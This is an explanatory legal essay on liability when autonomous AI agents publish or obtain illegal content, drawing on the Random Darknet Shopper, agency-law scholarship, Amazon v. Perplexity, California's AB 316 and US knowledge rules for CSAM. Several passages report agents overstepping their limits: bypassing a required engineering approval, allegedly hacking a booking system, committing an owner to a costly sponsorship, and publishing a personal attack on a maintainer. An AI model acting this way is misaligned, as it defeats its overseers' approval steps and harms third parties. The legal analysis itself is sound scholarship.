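# Who is liable when an autonomous agent distributes illegal content its owner never saw

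## The question, the people involved and the kinds of illegal content

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing, downloading, posting or sending files, without a person approving each step. Its owner is the person or firm that set it running and for whom it acts. Owners often look only at the finished result, so an agent can obtain or publish something unlawful that its owner never saw and did not want. None of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union has comprehensive liability rules written for this situation. Courts and prosecutors there have to apply older law on crime, copyright, defamation, negligence and defective products, most of which assumes that a human chose to do the act. The two questions are which person or company is liable for the content and how much that person or company must have known about it.

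### The Random Darknet Shopper

The best-known early case involved a very simple program. In late 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a bot that shopped on Agora, a marketplace on the darknet, which people reach through anonymising software. Once a week for three months, The World (2015) reported, the bot chose an item at random, paid for it in bitcoin and had the seller post it to the Kunst Halle Sankt Gallen, a Swiss gallery, which displayed the goods. The bot had $100 a week to spend. According to *The Art Bot That Bought 10 Pills of Ecstasy* (2014), Agora then offered about 16,000 items, many of them illicit. The bot bought trainers, a *Lord of the Rings* e-book collection and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, but also counterfeit jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

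On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor of St. Gallen seized the work. Sophos, citing the artists' blog, reported that the stated purpose was to keep the drugs from endangering other people. Three months later the prosecutor returned everything except the pills. *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015) reported that the authorities had tested the pills, found MDMA and destroyed them. A Swiss police official confirmed that the artists would face no charges, according to Time's *A Drug-Buying Robot Has Been Freed From Police Custody*. Vice counted twelve of the thirteen purchases as legal, which is hard to reconcile with the counterfeit jeans and the passport scan.

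The prosecutor's reasons are public only because the artists quoted the order on their blog. *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* (Shepherd, 2015) reproduces a passage in which the prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate", and that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised outweighed the small risk the exhibited drugs posed to others. This justification clears whoever was responsible because the purpose was good enough, so the prosecutor did not need to decide whether a bot's purchase counts as its owner's. The reasoning also concerns possession and display. The pills had reached the gallery in November, and the artists knew what they were exhibiting. The quoted passages do not address the earlier moment, when the bot had bought the drugs and no human yet knew.

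The artists told The Guardian, in an interview quoted by Sophos, that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". They relied on a lawyer's advice that Swiss protection for art would cover them. But Weisskopf argued to Vice that they had never possessed the drugs, since nobody had found any in their pockets.

The law professor Ryan Calo had put almost the same facts to a conference panel the year before. Crimes commonly require *mens rea*, a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and someone who programs a shopping bot to surprise herself does not intend to buy contraband. In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, Calo therefore saw a prospect of "crimes without perpetrators". But he was less forgiving of the artists in the actual case, in remarks reprinted in The Mary Sue's *Welp, Computers are Ordering Illegal Drugs From the Internet Now*. He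 suggested that they might not be liable under a statute against knowingly buying drugs, but might well be liable under one against doing so recklessly, because they had released the bot where some unlawful result was close to certain. He thought that leaving it there until contraband turned up was hard to distinguish from intent.

### What an agent does between instruction and result

The Shopper was independent only in that it picked items at random from a catalogue its makers could have read themselves. Present-day agents work differently. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on the views of more than 20 lawyers, officials, academics and industry representatives. It identifies three features of agents that matter for liability: they can act without human intervention, make plans, and use tools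 to change things outside themselves.

The owner types a goal in ordinary language. A large language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and selects a tool for the first one, such as a web search, a database query or a browser. If the tool is a browser, the model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, which separate software carries out. The model then receives a new screenshot and selects the next action, or tries another approach if the last one failed. This loop continues until the model treats the goal as met. Depending on the setup, a person approves the steps along the way or sees only the outcome.

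When an ordinary chatbot produces text or images, the user decides whether to use them and has a chance to notice that something is wrong. An agent that can post or send files removes that chance unless somebody deliberately adds a step for human review.

Agents also act in ways that their owners did not choose. IMDA's group heard of a coding agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval and installed the fix. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

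IMDA suggests that existing law can attribute an agent's actions to the person who instructed it when the agent follows those instructions, and that the difficulty begins when it departs from them. Illegal content often fits neither case clearly. For example, an agent told to collect and publish pictures may follow that instruction and still publish an unlawful picture its owner never asked for.

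### The four parties

Besides the people whom the content harms, four parties matter for liability.

- The **owner** gives the instruction and receives the benefit of the task.
- The **deployer** is the business that configures an agent and either uses it or offers it to others, typically by subscription.
- The **developer** trained the model or built the agent software.
- The **host** is the website or service on which the content ends up.

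IMDA uses finer categories, separating those who supply models, tools, platforms for building agents, and finished systems. For most questions about illegal content, all of them can be treated as developers, though which of them left out a filter may matter a great deal in a particular lawsuit.

One party can fill several roles. A company that trains a model and also sells a personal assistant built on it is both developer and deployer. A firm that configures an agent for its own office is both deployer and owner. Statutes also define these roles in their own ways. The EU's AI Act treats anyone who uses an AI system professionally as a deployer, but excludes individuals who use one for personal, non-professional purposes. IMDA's group briefly considered whether Alice, the private user in its worked example, should count as a deployer because she had set goals and limits for her agent, but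 kept her as a user.

The host may be a victim if an agent breaks into its systems or fills them with unlawful files, but it may also be a defendant because the public reaches the content through its service.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Solicitors Journal explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties, pay damages or hold an intention that counts in court, and that AI agents are not legal persons. An agent owns nothing that a claimant could collect, and a prison sentence or a fine would mean nothing to it.

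In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A customer had relied on incorrect information from the chatbot that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The customer received $812.02, including interest and fees. The decision has limited authority because the tribunal handles small sums, and it concerned a company's statements on its own site. Liability is harder to determine when an agent posts a file to somebody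 else's service.

English lawyers have reached the same starting point. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, addresses harm that nobody causes deliberately. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot incur liability. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, as *respondeat superior* does for employers and employees. It requires a first wrongdoer whom the law recognises, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such.

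So liability has to fall on a human being or a company. Identifying which one was rarely difficult with older machines, because guns and lockpicks are only tools of the people who commit crimes with them. Schneier, in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, took the Shopper as a sign that the link between people and what their machines do weakens as machines become more autonomous. According to Solicitors Journal in August 2026, there was no known court decision directly about agents, but judges in related cases had consistently focused on whoever designed, used or profited from the software rather than on the software itself.

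### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

A single file can expose the same person to three different kinds of proceedings.

In a criminal case the state prosecutes and the court can punish the defendant, with prison for the worst offences. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind. In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money or for an order to take the content down. The claimant only has to show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not, and for some wrongs the defendant's ignorance is no defence. Regulatory liability arises when a public authority enforces duties that a statute places on a business. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their obligations.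 Such a fine depends on the company's own failure to meet a duty, so the Commission does not have to show that the company knew of a particular image.

The American Take It Down Act creates both criminal and regulatory liability. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and prosecutors can charge the person who posts them. It also requires covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report, and a regulator can take action against platforms that ignore the report.

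### Kinds of illegal content

The state of mind required for liability depends heavily on the type of content. The table gives the usual position in American and British law and leaves out many exceptions. Recklessness here means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would.

| Content | Usual mental state for a crime | Usual mental state for a civil claim |
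|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Knowledge of what the image shows | Generally the same as for the crime |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Knowing or intentional sharing, often with a test of what the sharer reasonably believed | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the missing consent (US federal claim) |
| Copyright-infringing files | Wilfulness (US); knowledge or reason to believe (UK) | None for direct infringement |
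| Defamation | No offence in England; varies among US states | At least negligence in most US cases; none for the main publisher in England |
| Malware | Knowledge and intent to cause damage (US); intent or recklessness (UK) | Negligence can be enough |

An owner who truly knew nothing is therefore in a strong position against a charge of possessing CSAM, but a weak one against a claim from a photographer whose picture has been copied. Lawyers call liability "strict" when it requires no mental state. The claimant must still show that the defendant did the copying or publishing, which may be the main point of dispute when an agent is involved. On defamation, for example, the UK statement ties liability to whether a person "published" the AI's output. Slaughter and May report that a business that sets an AI system to publish statements to the public could count as the publisher, and that the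 publisher may be harder to identify in other situations.

### The shop owner's archive

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop pays for a subscription to an agent service. The company that runs the service, the deployer, built it on a model from a separate developer. Hoping to attract customers, the shop owner asks the agent to collect images and articles on the history of cycling and publish them as an archive.

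The agent searches the open web, visits several hundred pages and downloads what matches the theme into storage attached to the owner's account. It writes captions, arranges the material and uploads copies to a commercial web host. The owner opens the front page, likes it and reads no further.

One of the files is a CSAM image that came from a badly labelled picture collection. Forty of the photographs and articles are under copyright, and their owners have not given permission. One article falsely accuses a living, named mechanic of stealing from customers.

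In the Swiss gallery case, the artists sent their bot to a market full of contraband and meant to exhibit whatever it bought. The bicycle shop owner, by contrast, sent an agent to the ordinary web for old pictures of bicycles and had no particular reason to expect anything criminal. But the unlawful material has been in the owner's storage and on a public website, under the shop's name, since the day the agent finished. The subscription company keeps a log of every page the agent visited and every file it downloaded. The owner has access to the log but has never opened it. So far, nobody has complained to the owner, the subscription company or the host.

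## When an agent's act counts as its owner's

If the owner of the bicycle shop had employed a human assistant to compile the archive, the photographers and the mechanic could seek compensation from the owner under the familiar rule of *respondeat superior*. It makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in doing the job, even if the employer took every care and knew nothing about them. The shop owner used software instead, and it is unclear whether the rule covers software. American legal scholars have proposed several ways of extending or replacing it. A simpler view treats the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as the act of the person using it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court took that view under one computer-misuse statute.

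### The rule between humans

A claimant who relies on respondeat superior must prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, that the employee committed a wrong, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job.

An employment relationship depends on control. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a hirer who directs both the result and the methods of the work is an employer. A hirer who specifies only the result has engaged an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. A shop is therefore liable for a collision caused by its own delivery driver, but usually not for one caused by a courier firm it hires.

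The employee must also have committed a wrong, because vicarious liability only extends the employee's existing liability to the employer. If a cyclist swerves into the van while the driver is taking proper care, the driver has committed no wrong, so the employer is not liable under this rule.

An employee who does assigned work carelessly is still acting within the scope of employment, but one who leaves the work for private ends may not be. Courts call a small deviation, such as stopping for lunch on a delivery route, a detour, and the employer remains liable. A substantial departure, such as taking the van to the seaside for the weekend, is a frolic, and the employer's vicarious liability ends because the employee is then acting independently.

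An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in training or supervising staff. That claim rests on the employer's fault, so the claimant can bring it without meeting the requirements of respondeat superior.

### Whether a program can be an employee

In American law, a legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee is one kind of legal agent. The standard reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship that both sides consent to, and its commentary excludes computer programs, which "at present" are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

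*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) reports an apparent consensus that this is still the law, but shows that the support for it is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The words "at present" allow for the answer to change as technology does. The commentary cites only one article, from 2000, and omits earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion. John Fischer, for example, argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer as it would use a human legal agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law has always dealt with legal agents who exercise discretion and sometimes disobey.

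Other scholars side with the *Restatement*. Anthony Bellia thought that a relationship between a person and a bot with real authority would be unrecognisable as agency. Shawn Bayern thought that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed a continuum on which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a program becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman came close to the opposite conclusion. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so in Chesterman's view the doctrine stops being useful where an AI system's autonomy causes the most trouble. An upload that nobody asked for is one such case.

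A court could also borrow the employment rule without holding that a program is a legal agent. The best-known proposal of this kind is Anat Lior's 2020 article *AI Entities as AI Agents*, which draws an "AI respondeat superior analogy". The analogy treats the AI system as the employee and the person or company behind it as the employer. This would help victims, because an employer is liable without proof of fault.

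The analogy is weaker on the employer's side. Employers can pay staff to behave well, watch them and dismiss them, and part of the economic case for making employers liable depends on this. Kolt doubts that any of these methods would work reliably on agents. Financial rewards may not change how an agent pursues a goal. Supervision may fail when the agent works too fast for a person to follow or takes steps that nobody would expect, and it is unclear how anyone could fine software or damage its reputation. Instructions can also leave too much open. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, which does not settle which methods are off limits or when the agent should come back for consent. Kolt therefore uses agency law to describe the problems that agents create, and does not claim that courts can apply it to agents directly.

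It is also unclear who the employer would be. The shop owner gave the instruction, but the subscription company configured the agent and the developer trained the model, and both continue to shape what the agent does. Christina Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that such "shadow principals" undermine the aims of agency law, which currently lacks the tools to deal with them. Lee would adapt the doctrine rather than abandon it.

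### Whether there is a wrong to pass up

Even if a court accepted the analogy, it would still have to find that the agent committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach. For this reason, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement rules out vicarious liability for an AI system. Some wrongs also require a state of mind, and a program has none that a court would recognise.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a way around both obstacles. They observe that the law often does not examine what a person actually intended. Sometimes it ascribes an intention, so that a person who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to result is treated as having intended it. Elsewhere it applies an objective standard, such as the reasonable care that negligence law requires. Under their proposal for AI, courts would presume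 that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to at least a standard of reasonable care.

Their guiding principle is that replacing a human with software should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Contract law already works this way. A Connecticut statute they cite allows two automated systems to form a binding contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms.

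Ayres and Balkin also explain why the usual argument for subjective standards does not apply to software. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the messages would frighten others, because it feared that people would otherwise censor their own lawful speech. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply the same rule to it.

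This answers the objection that software has no mind, but it leaves open which of two rules applies. Under respondeat superior, a careful employer is still liable for a careless employee. If courts judged the agent's conduct as they would an employee's and attributed the result to the owner, a careful owner would be liable too. But Ayres and Balkin mostly ask whether the humans behind the program took reasonable care, and under that test a careful owner would not be liable. Their proposal would also weaken the mental requirement in some statutes. Where a statute requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would hold the people responsible for an AI program to a standard of reasonableness. That is a considerable change to make by analogy, and they present it as a proposal rather than as existing law.

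*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argues that legal intent is a device for allocating responsibility rather than a report of what happens in someone's mind. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed an offer. Courts can also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds. The paper therefore treats an agent's legal status and the attribution of its conduct as separate questions, so the law can attribute an agent's acts to an identifiable human principal without the agent being a legal person.

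The paper proposes five factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, list them:

- the gap between what a human directed and what the system did;
- whether it pushed on towards its objective past obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional engagement;
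- how far anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour;
- the setting, including high-risk uses and vulnerable users.

Lee and colleagues point out that these factors are not yet elements of any recognised legal test. Some are also hard to apply. An agent that works around obstacles looks purposeful, but it is less obvious why an agent should count as having intended more or less because nobody can explain its behaviour.

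Gervais and Nay rely heavily on the contract cases, which also fit purchases better than illegal content. American statutes on electronic transactions enforce contracts that software makes without human review. According to Gervais and Nay, deciding to deploy the software for transactions supplies the necessary intent. That is convincing because a person who installs an ordering system wants it to place orders. The shop owner likewise wanted the agent to publish pictures, so this general intention may cover each upload, but it does not mean the owner knew what a particular picture showed.

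### Whether an unrequested upload is part of the job

If a court accepted both the employment analogy and the existence of a wrong, the owner would argue that nobody asked for those particular files. This argument would probably fail if the agent were a human employee. An assistant hired to collect and publish old photographs who includes forty without permission is still doing the job, though badly. The same is true of the article about the mechanic.

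The frolic exception is harder to apply to an autonomous agent. A driver is on a frolic when pursuing his or her own ends. An agent has no private life, so on a literal reading it can never be on a frolic, and its owner would be liable however far it strayed. To avoid that result, a court would need another way to decide when an agent has left its task.

Yao proposes a framework that borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained intentional action through plans and the way people fit their plans together. Under this framework, a court can read the agent's log and look for the step at which the agent departed from what its owner had authorised. Yao does not claim that an agent truly shares a plan with its owner. The court would ask whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within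 the agent's declared capabilities and permissions. It would also ask whether the agent, without asking for confirmation, did something irreversible, legally significant, harmful to third parties or outside the user's ordinary environment.

If no chain connects the harmful step to the owner's goal, or the agent has adopted a new aim without putting it to the owner, Yao classifies the step as "autonomous drift", the software counterpart of a frolic. The owner is then no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is liable for a defective product. If the step serves the owner's goal but the owner never approved it as a means, Yao applies the control test. An owner who sets a goal and leaves the methods to the agent resembles the client of an independent contractor, so liability should fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained, and not automatically on the owner.

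Yao uses two incidents to show the difference between an unapproved method and drift. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and after organisers threatened to bar him, he spent nearly €4,000 to attend. A sponsorship is a way to get into Davos, so this was an unapproved method and not drift.

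The other incident, from February 2026, is closer to illegal content. A volunteer who maintains a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personalised attack on the volunteer. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao divides the episode into stages: delegating the coding and blogging was ordinary, turning criticism of the code into an attack on a person moved towards drift, and publishing the attack without confirmation raised a question about the system's design. The operator's own liability would depend on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted and whether there had been warning signs.

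The emphasis on logs is useful because they often record what the agent did far better than anyone could remember it. The contractor analogy is less persuasive. When a human contractor causes harm, the client is not liable, but the victim can sue the contractor. Here the agent is software, so Yao treats the developer or deployer as the contractor, although neither may have agreed to do the owner's particular task. The control test could also reward inattention, since an owner who directs every step looks like an employer and is liable, while one who gives a single instruction and stops watching looks like a client and is not. Yao reduces this problem by allowing a court to assign part of the loss to an owner who knowingly switched the agent to an autonomous mode, but many owners will never have made that choice or will not remember making it.

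### The agent as a tool

All these proposals treat the agent as something like a worker. If it is only a tool, the owner's liability is direct, like that of someone who publishes a libel with a printing press. There is then no need to show that the software was employed, that it committed a wrong or that it acted within the scope of its job.

The most important decision on this view is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can carry out tasks such as shopping. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to label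 the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set the injunction aside. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The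 user accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not. McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers a person who causes the access.

Two earlier cases involving Facebook had different outcomes. In *Power Ventures*, the court held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook, but assumed without much discussion that the company itself was accessing Facebook's servers. In *BrandTotal*, the court found no access where a browser extension passively collected data already on the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than that extension, but Ropes & Gray report that the judges found it decisive that Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's.

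The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an AI assistant. That worry is somewhat at odds with the result, since the ruling identifies the user as the person who accesses the site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's post, asked where the decision leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible. The court noted only that Amazon could still regulate access through its contract terms with users.

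The ruling's reach is uncertain. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a "new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence or defamation). They also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on a limited record. FindLaw reported that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

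A different technical design could therefore produce a different answer. Many agents run on the provider's servers rather than in the user's browser, so the provider's servers contact the outside website. According to a report that Stockopedia carried, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that even Comet could be seen as Perplexity walking in with a key the user had handed it. Tung added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. Goldman pointed to two older disputes with different outcomes. In the Cablevision case, customers of a remote video-recording service counted as making the copies because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG had supplied ticket brokers with automated buying software and continued to help them run it. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what a provider does for its users,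 and to treat the provider as the actor once its involvement passes a point that nobody can yet identify.

Kolt rejects the premise and describes agents as actors rather than tools, because they independently pursue complex goals. The disagreement matters more when the agent does something remote from the owner's instruction than when it does what the owner typed, since in the second case a court can call the agent a tool and attribute the act to the owner. It is easy to say that Comet's users accessed Amazon, because they had sent the assistant there. It is much less natural to say that the operator of the coding agent used a tool to publish an attack, because the operator did not set out to attack anybody.

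Even if an agent is properly described as its owner's tool, that establishes only who did the act. A person who uses a tool acts with their own knowledge and intent. As the law firm Shumaker observes, statutes that depend on what someone "knows" or "intends" may require courts to decide whose conduct and intent to attribute to an agent's actions, and the Ninth Circuit announced no general rule for doing so.

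### What California's AB 316 leaves to be proved

In California, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316, which became law in October 2025 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It covers the developer, the subscription company and the shop owner.

Lee and colleagues explain that the statute does not create strict liability, and that it preserves other defences as well as evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the division of a loss according to each party's share of the blame). A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim. In negligence, that means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. In defamation, it means showing that the defendant published the statement and,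 usually, was at least negligent about whether it was true.

AB 316 also does not make the agent's act the defendant's. It removes a defence, but the claimant must still connect the defendant to the harm in some other way, such as through the tool view or the defendant's own carelessness. An owner cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but can present evidence that no reasonable person would have foreseen what it did. Much of that evidence will concern how independently the agent behaved, so it may be hard to separate from the barred defence. Yao describes the statute as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to that defence.

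The statute has no effect on criminal prosecutions. It is also unlikely to govern copyright claims, which arise under federal law.

### The archive under these rules

Assume the bicycle shop is in California. The log records the owner's goal, followed by an unbroken series of searches, downloads and uploads that served it. The agent had permission to publish, and it published material affecting other people without asking for confirmation. Under Yao's four questions, this is not drift. Because the owner set the goal and left the methods to the agent, Yao would look first to the subscription company and the developer, and ask why the service didn't require confirmation before publication. Under Lior's analogy, the owner is instead liable, as an employer would be, because collecting and uploading was the agent's job and it did the job badly.

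The only real candidate for independent contractor is the subscription company, which is a legal person and took the owner's money. The owner could argue that the company undertook to compile the archive and chose to use software to do it. The company would reply that it sells access to a tool and never took on the work, and its contract terms will probably support that. *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps the company only in part. If the agent ran on the company's own servers, those servers contacted the picture collections and the web host, an arrangement the Ninth Circuit did not consider.

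Direct copyright infringement requires no guilty state of mind, so liability for the forty copyrighted works depends mainly on who made and published the copies. Under the tool view, that is the shop owner, who asked for copies and published them under the shop's name.

The mechanic's claim depends more on care. A human assistant who reprinted an accusation of theft without checking it would probably have been negligent, and the shop owner would have been liable for that. Ayres and Balkin would not let the owner escape that liability by using software instead. Under present law, the mechanic's safer course is to argue that the owner was personally careless in publishing an archive after reading only its front page. AB 316 prevents the owner from replying that the agent picked the article by itself. The owner can still argue that a reasonable shopkeeper would not have expected a libel in a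 collection about old bicycles.

The CSAM image is different because both the crime and the usual civil claims require knowledge. A human assistant who uploaded the file without knowing what it showed would generally have committed no wrong, so there would be no liability to pass to the employer. But a human assistant would very likely have looked at the image first and known what it showed. Because an agent did the job instead, no human saw the image, and neither the tool view nor AB 316 treats the owner as having known what it showed.

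## What an owner must have known to commit a crime

The bicycle shop's website shows a CSAM image to anyone who finds the right page, and the owner does not know it. Whether the owner has committed a crime depends on their state of mind and on the country. American prosecutors must prove that the owner knew what kind of image it was. In England the owner may have to prove that they did not know. In Australia prosecutors need only prove that the owner knowingly took an unjustified risk.

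### Degrees of guilty knowledge

| State of mind | Meaning | What it would look like in the archive case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acting in order to bring about a result | The owner sets up the archive as a cover for sharing CSAM |
| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true | The owner opens the image, sees what it shows and leaves it online |
| Wilful blindness | Believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation | The agent's notes on one collection convince the owner that it probably contains CSAM, so the owner tells the agent to stop writing notes |
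| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without good reason | The owner knows that a file dump has a reputation for abuse images, but sends the agent there for rare posters |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Recognising that a result is possible and accepting it | The owner sends the agent to the same dump and thinks that if some of the files are illegal, so be it |

Negligence ranks below all of these, and serious crimes seldom rest on it alone.

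*Dolus eventualis* is a concept in German and other continental law. German courts treat it as a form of intent, so it is enough for most intentional crimes, including the distribution of CSAM. They distinguish it from conscious negligence, where a person sees the danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen. Two German shop owners could therefore know the same facts and send their agents to the same file dump, but only the one who had accepted the bad outcome would have acted with intent. A court applying the Anglo-American test of recklessness would ask whether each owner was aware of the risk and whether taking it was justified, regardless of that attitude, and would probably find both owners reckless.

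### The American rule for CSAM

Section 2252A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* applies to anyone who "knowingly receives or distributes" child pornography, the statute's term for CSAM. A first offence carries between five and twenty years in prison. Knowing possession carries up to ten years, or up to twenty if an image shows a prepubescent child or one under 12. Section 2252, an older provision on the same subject, also uses the word "knowingly".

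The word "knowingly" in section 2252 could mean that a person needs to know only that they are handing over a file, or that they must also know what is in it. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the second meaning in *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994). Rubin Gottesman's company had sold an undercover police officer 49 videotapes of an actress who was under 18 when she made them. On the most natural grammatical reading, "knowingly" applied only to verbs such as "transports" and "receives". Chief Justice Rehnquist thought this reading led to absurd results, because it would make criminals of a chemist who returns a roll of film without inspecting it, a new tenant who stores the previous tenant's unopened post, and a courier who carries a box marked "film". The Court held that a defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. This did not help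 Gottesman, because the trial court had found that he knew the actress's age.

The shop owner, like the chemist, passes on a batch of pictures without looking at them. The owner set out to collect pictures, while the chemist only accepted a customer's film, but collecting pictures of bicycles is just as innocent as accepting film.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the majority had rewritten the statute, and that people who knowingly deal in hard-core pornography could fairly bear the risk that a performer was under age. But he objected to punishing people who did not know they were handling pornography, and would have struck the statute down for that reason. An owner who asked only for cycling history would escape conviction under either opinion.

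*Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it an offence to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that booksellers who were liable for books they had not read would stock only books they had read, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

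The same reasoning applies to agents, though less strongly. An owner who was criminally liable for every unseen file would confine the agent to material somebody had already checked, and much lawful material would never be collected or published. But software can compare thousands of images with a list of known CSAM in moments, whereas a bookseller in 1959 could not read the whole stock. A duty to run that comparison would suppress much less lawful speech, although the comparison would miss images not yet on the list.

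*Smith* did not settle how much less than knowledge a legislature may require. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of possessing CSAM. Congress could therefore probably adopt a recklessness rule for owners of agents, but it has not done so. Ayres and Balkin propose replacing knowledge with a standard of reasonable care, which would be harder to defend in a criminal case about publishing.

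### Wilful blindness

People cannot avoid a knowledge requirement by arranging not to find out. The leading American statement of this rule is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, using a model sold outside the United States that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer that the design was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known of SEB's patent.

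The test requires a defendant both to believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and to act deliberately to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may fall short of a high probability, and because indifference requires no active effort. Although the case was about patents, the Court took the doctrine from criminal law and described it as well established there.

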